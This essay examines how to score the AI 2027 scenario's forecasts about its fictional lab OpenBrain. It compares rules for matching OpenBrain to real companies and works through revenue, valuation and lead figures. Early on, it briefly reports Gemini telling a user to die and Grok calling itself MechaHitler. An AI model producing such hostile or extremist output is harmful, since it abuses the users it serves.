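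The State of AI Report, an annual review that grades its own forecasts, predicted that a Chinese lab, which it didn't name, would overtake the American labs on a major leaderboard. It counted this as correct when Kimi K3 came first on one web development leaderboard in July 2026, though it noted that this wasn't overall or sustained supremacy. Because any Chinese lab and any major leaderboard would count, the forecast was much easier to meet than it sounds.

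The same rule counts against a forecast that something won't happen. *AI 2027* predicts no more incidents in 2025 as extreme as Gemini telling a user to die. That year, xAI's chatbot Grok started calling itself MechaHitler. If any company's scandal counts, the prediction probably failed, even though few readers would think OpenBrain represents xAI.

The capability-leader rule takes all the figures from the company with the most capable AI on the forecast date. This is closest to OpenBrain's role in the story, but a revenue forecast scores worse when the company with the best model isn't the one with the most revenue. One critic noted that large sales to businesses often take longer to close than OpenBrain's lead of three to nine months, so a company could lose the lead before it was paid for those sales. The forecast scores too well if a rich company takes the lead in December and the scorer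 counts its revenue for the whole year. The rule also needs an agreed test of capability, and the top place on such tests changes every few months.

Contributors to *AI 2027* haven't all used the same rule. FutureSearch, a company that contributed to the scenario, identifies the leading developer as "likely OpenAI" in *OpenAI Revenue Projections to 2027* (2025). In *Comments on "AI 2027"* (2025), Randaly also read OpenBrain's revenue as OpenAI's, and objected that $140 billion in 2027 was more than OpenAI expected to earn in 2029. Romeo Dean, one of the scenario's authors, replied that the forecast was for roughly the maximum of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, which is the best-on-each-measure rule. He added that the company ahead in capability might not have the most revenue. He used a still looser rule in his compute forecast for AI 2027, where he notes that "leading AI company"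 can be read as the top one to three.

### How the AI Futures Project graded itself

The AI Futures Project published its own scores in February 2026 in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, which gives each quantitative prediction a pace. A pace of 1 means that reality kept up with the scenario, and 0.5 means that it moved half as fast. The real-world results used for these scores come from different companies.

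| Prediction for 2025 | Forecast | Company used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain's annualized revenue | $18 billion | OpenAI | About $20 billion |
| OpenBrain's valuation | $500 billion by June | OpenAI | $500 billion by October |
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs | 85% by mid-2025 | Anthropic (Opus 4.1) | 74.5% |
| Largest training run | Well beyond GPT-4.5 | Any leading company | Probably none larger than GPT-4.5 |
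| OpenBrain's lead | 3–9 months | None named | 0–2 months |

The coding prediction was about AI agents in general, so it was right to use the best score from any company. The revenue prediction was about OpenBrain, so the result depended heavily on which real company stood in for it. Anthropic's revenue run rate was about $9 billion at the start of 2026. If the project had used Anthropic for revenue as well as for coding, the revenue figure would have been half the forecast instead of slightly ahead of it.

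I don't think the project chose OpenAI to improve its score. Dean had stated the maximum rule publicly in April 2025, before anyone knew the results, and OpenAI had the highest revenue. But he stated it in a comment thread that few readers of the scenario would have seen. The forecasters graded themselves, but the project put every prediction and result in a public spreadsheet, so a sceptic can redo the scores with another company. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) found that the field lacks both resolved forecasts and independent validation of its influential models.

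The February grading put the overall pace at about 65%, and the project's July update put it nearer 75%. Comparing the two depends on how the predictions were averaged. In February, the project got 58–66% by averaging categories of prediction. The 15 individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, higher mainly because seven of them were about computing power, which was mostly on pace.

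The difference between 65% and 75% affects the dates people take from the scenario. In the story, the rise from fully automated coding to superintelligence runs through 2027, or from about 21 to 32 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, those months become 32 and 49, which puts it between late 2027 and mid-2029. At 75%, it would end in late 2028, about half a year sooner. (The project itself expects somewhat later dates, because it thinks growth in computing power and staff will slow down.)

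### OpenBrain's $35 billion

Even once graders have settled which real company to compare with the invented one, *AI 2027* has more than one revenue forecast for 2026. The main text gives $35 billion for the year, and Dean's compute forecast gives $45 billion. According to the February grading, the scenario has the leading company reaching $55 billion in annualized revenue.

The $35 billion and the $55 billion fit together, because one is revenue booked over the year and the other is a run rate. When a run rate grows steadily, the revenue booked over a year is:

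booked revenue = (run rate at the end − run rate at the start) ÷ ln(run rate at the end ÷ run rate at the start)

OpenBrain starts 2026 with annualized revenue of $18 billion. If that grows at a constant percentage rate to $55 billion by the end of the year, its revenue for the year is 37 ÷ ln(55/18), or about $33 billion. The $45 billion figure is harder to reconcile with these numbers and looks like a separate estimate.

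People confused run rate with booked revenue when discussing OpenAI's 2025 revenue. Ma (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s revenue is ‘well more’ than reports*, describes Altman objecting to a figure of $13 billion a year. SiliconANGLE (2025) concluded that he was talking about run rates, and put the year's revenue at $15 billion. OpenAI's chief financial officer then said that annualized revenue had topped $20 billion in 2025, up from about $6 billion, according to Fortune (2026). By the formula above, growth from $6 billion to $20 billion gives about $12 billion of booked revenue, so the reported $13 billion is compatible with her figure.

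Neither company has a booked total for 2026 yet, so the latest figures are all run rates, and the most recent of these don't come from company statements.

| Company | Run rate | When | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Over $20 billion | 2025 | Its chief financial officer |
| OpenAI | Over $40 billion | August 2026 | The Business Times |
| OpenAI | Near $50 billion | Autumn 2026 | FutureSearch, an outside forecaster |
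| OpenAI | Near $70 billion | Late September 2026 | Axios, from unnamed sources |
| Anthropic | $14 billion | February 2026 | The company |
| Anthropic | Over $65 billion | End of July 2026 | Reuters, from one unnamed source |

The two autumn figures for OpenAI are far apart. Some of the gap might come from accounting, since a gross figure includes money that a company passes on to partners and a net figure doesn't. FutureSearch reports that OpenAI's managers have suggested $70 billion or more for the end of 2026 without specifying whether that is gross or net. If it is gross, FutureSearch expects a net figure in the low to mid $60 billions. That difference is too small to explain the whole gap.

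These run rates are enough for a rough estimate of booked revenue. Suppose OpenAI's run rate grew steadily from $20 billion in January to $40 billion in mid-August, then to $50 billion by the end of September, and stayed there for the rest of the year. OpenAI would book about $36 billion in 2026. If its run rate reached $70 billion instead of $50 billion, it would book about $42 billion. Suppose Anthropic's run rate grew from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter, then to $65 billion by the end of July, and stayed there. Anthropic would book about $47 billion.

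| Rule | Referent | Estimated revenue, 2026 | At least $35 billion? | At least $45 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed company, chosen in April 2025 | OpenAI | $36–42 billion | Yes | No |
| Best on this measure | Anthropic | $47 billion | Yes | Yes, narrowly |
| Capability leader on 31 December | OpenAI, if it leads | $36–42 billion | Yes | No |
| | Anthropic, if it leads | $47 billion | Yes | Yes, narrowly |
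| | Google DeepMind, if it leads | Not public | Unknown | Unknown |

The $35 billion prediction therefore looks good for either company, though somewhat low for Anthropic. But small changes in the revenue figures could affect this assessment. If OpenAI's figures are gross and its net revenue is 10% lower, the bottom of its range falls to about $33 billion. If the source on Anthropic was wrong and the company's July run rate was $55 billion, its total falls to about $41 billion, and neither company reaches $45 billion.

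If Google or Meta takes the lead, Dean's compute forecast counts only its AI revenue and costs, as if the AI business were a separate startup. This rule is sensible, but an outsider scoring Google would have to guess how much of its advertising or cloud revenue to count.

A prediction market had most of these problems. Manifold's *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?* includes the prediction that OpenBrain will have revenue of $45 billion, and defines OpenBrain as the leading American AI company at the time. In July 2025, after a trader asked, the market's creator added a rule for companies that are part of a larger one. The creator did not specify until October that revenue meant revenue from January to December, not the run rate at the end of the year. On the estimates above, OpenAI's calendar-year revenue would be below $45 billion, but FutureSearch expects its run rate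 to be $63–68 billion at the end of the year. Traders who had bet on OpenAI's run rate might therefore lose even if they were right about it.

Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic have revenue of at least $100B* (2025) avoids part of this problem by listing three companies in advance. It applies the best-on-each-measure rule to those three only, so the forecast counts as correct if any of them reaches $100B, but not if only xAI or Meta does.

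Better figures may come from the companies' plans to go public. FutureSearch notes that OpenAI filed a confidential draft of its IPO documents on 8 June, a week after Anthropic. The public versions should include audited revenue, but OpenAI may wait until 2027 to list its shares.

### The $1 trillion valuation

Kokotajlo and Lifland write in a note that OpenBrain's valuation reaches $1 trillion over the course of 2025. If OpenAI is the fixed company, the prediction was wrong, since OpenAI was worth $500 billion in October, half the predicted value. The best-on-each-measure rule gives the same answer if it covers only AI startups, because FutureSearch describes OpenAI as the most valuable private company in the world at the time. If the rule allows whole corporations, the prediction was already true when *AI 2027* came out, because Alphabet was already worth more than $1 trillion.

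Under the capability-leader rule, the answer is still no if the leader was Anthropic, which announced a valuation of $380 billion in February 2026. If the leader was Google DeepMind, the question has no answer, because DeepMind has no share price of its own. Treating an AI division as a startup is already difficult for revenue. For a valuation, someone would have to estimate what investors would pay for the division if they could buy it separately.

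The prediction's date is also unclear. Lifland wrote in 2026 that valuations were close to the $1 trillion that the scenario predicted for April 2026, but the note suggests a date at least four months earlier. OpenAI's valuation was $852 billion in March, so an April deadline makes the prediction a near miss instead of a bad one. In September, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI was trying to raise money at about $1.4 trillion, which was an asking price and not yet a valuation.

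### When each figure comes true at a different company

The best-on-each-measure rule compares each figure with the real company that did best on that measure. This causes a problem only for composites, where every figure can come true even though no real company resembles the invented one. An author can create this mismatch by giving the composite the best of everything, and the scoring rule then hides the mismatch.

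*AI 2027* can score three out of three on a set of OpenBrain's traits if each trait is matched to a different company. OpenBrain earns $35 billion in 2026, spends $40 billion on computing power that year, and is building the biggest data centres in the world. On the estimates above, Anthropic has the highest revenue. OpenAI probably spends the most on computing power of the AI startups, with $50 billion planned for 2026 according to Epoch AI. xAI has the largest single data centre in operation.

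OpenAI alone would get two out of three, so the fault is fairly mild in this case. It is worse when the trait is a lead over everyone else. Suppose company A is two months ahead of its rivals in coding and company B is two months ahead in mathematics. A scorer who takes the best company on each measure would credit OpenBrain with a two-month lead in both subjects, although neither company is ahead overall. This rule can never find that OpenBrain is behind, because the scorer always treats the leading company on each measure as OpenBrain.

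One reader of the February grading doubted that any company was still in the lead, since different companies were ahead in different areas, and asked how the project could grade a lead of 0–2 months without saying whose it was. The project's estimate does count against the forecast of three to nine months, and it may well be right. But the project never separately scored the prediction that one company would have the lead, the revenue and the computing power all at once.

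An author can fix this by adding one prediction about the whole set, such as "a single company will meet at least four of these five forecasts". A scorer then counts how many each real company meets and reports the highest count. In the example with three traits, the scorer would report three out of three when scoring each trait separately and two out of three for the best single company. The difference between the two scores is the part of the forecast's success that comes from using different companies for different traits.

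### What to write down at publication

The author should decide how to match the invented company to real ones before any results are in. For a composite like OpenBrain, the capability-leader rule is probably the best choice, because the plot depends on one company being ahead. The author then has to name the test used to decide which company is ahead, and a second test in case the first is discontinued or every company gets full marks. If the author prefers to use the best company on each measure, the author should state that in the scenario, next to the first mention of the invented name.

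Each figure also needs a precise definition. "Revenue" could mean "revenue booked from 1 January to 31 December 2026, net of payments to partners, counting only AI products if the company is part of a larger one". Such definitions are dull to read, so they can go in a note. The author should also name a source for the figure, such as audited accounts, and a fallback in case the company never publishes them. Otherwise, a scorer may have to choose between a forecaster's figure of $50 billion and an unnamed source's figure of $70 billion.

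The date should be a specific day rather than a season, and it should be clear whether it is a deadline or a best guess. If a predicted valuation is reached four months late, the prediction was wrong as a deadline but fairly good as a best guess.

Scoring needs a separate rule for mergers. Suppose company A earns $20 billion in 2026, company B earns $18 billion, and they merge at the start of November. Counting both for the whole year gives $38 billion, which meets a $35 billion target that neither company came close to on its own. Counting A alone for ten months and both companies for the last two gives about $23 billion, assuming steady sales. The second method is a fairer way to score a forecast about A's growth. An author who expects mergers, as in Veld's four-company scenario, might prefer the first, but has to say so in advance.

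The scoring rules also need to cover a change in which company leads. For a single date, the scorer simply uses whichever company leads on that day. Growth is harder to score because the start and end figures can come from different companies. If the scorer uses OpenAI's run rate of $20 billion for the end of 2025 and Anthropic's $65 billion for July 2026, OpenBrain's revenue seems to have grown 3.3 times. But Anthropic's grew about seven times over those months, and OpenAI's roughly doubled by August. The author should therefore have the scorer pick the company that leads at the end of the period and use that company's figures for both dates.
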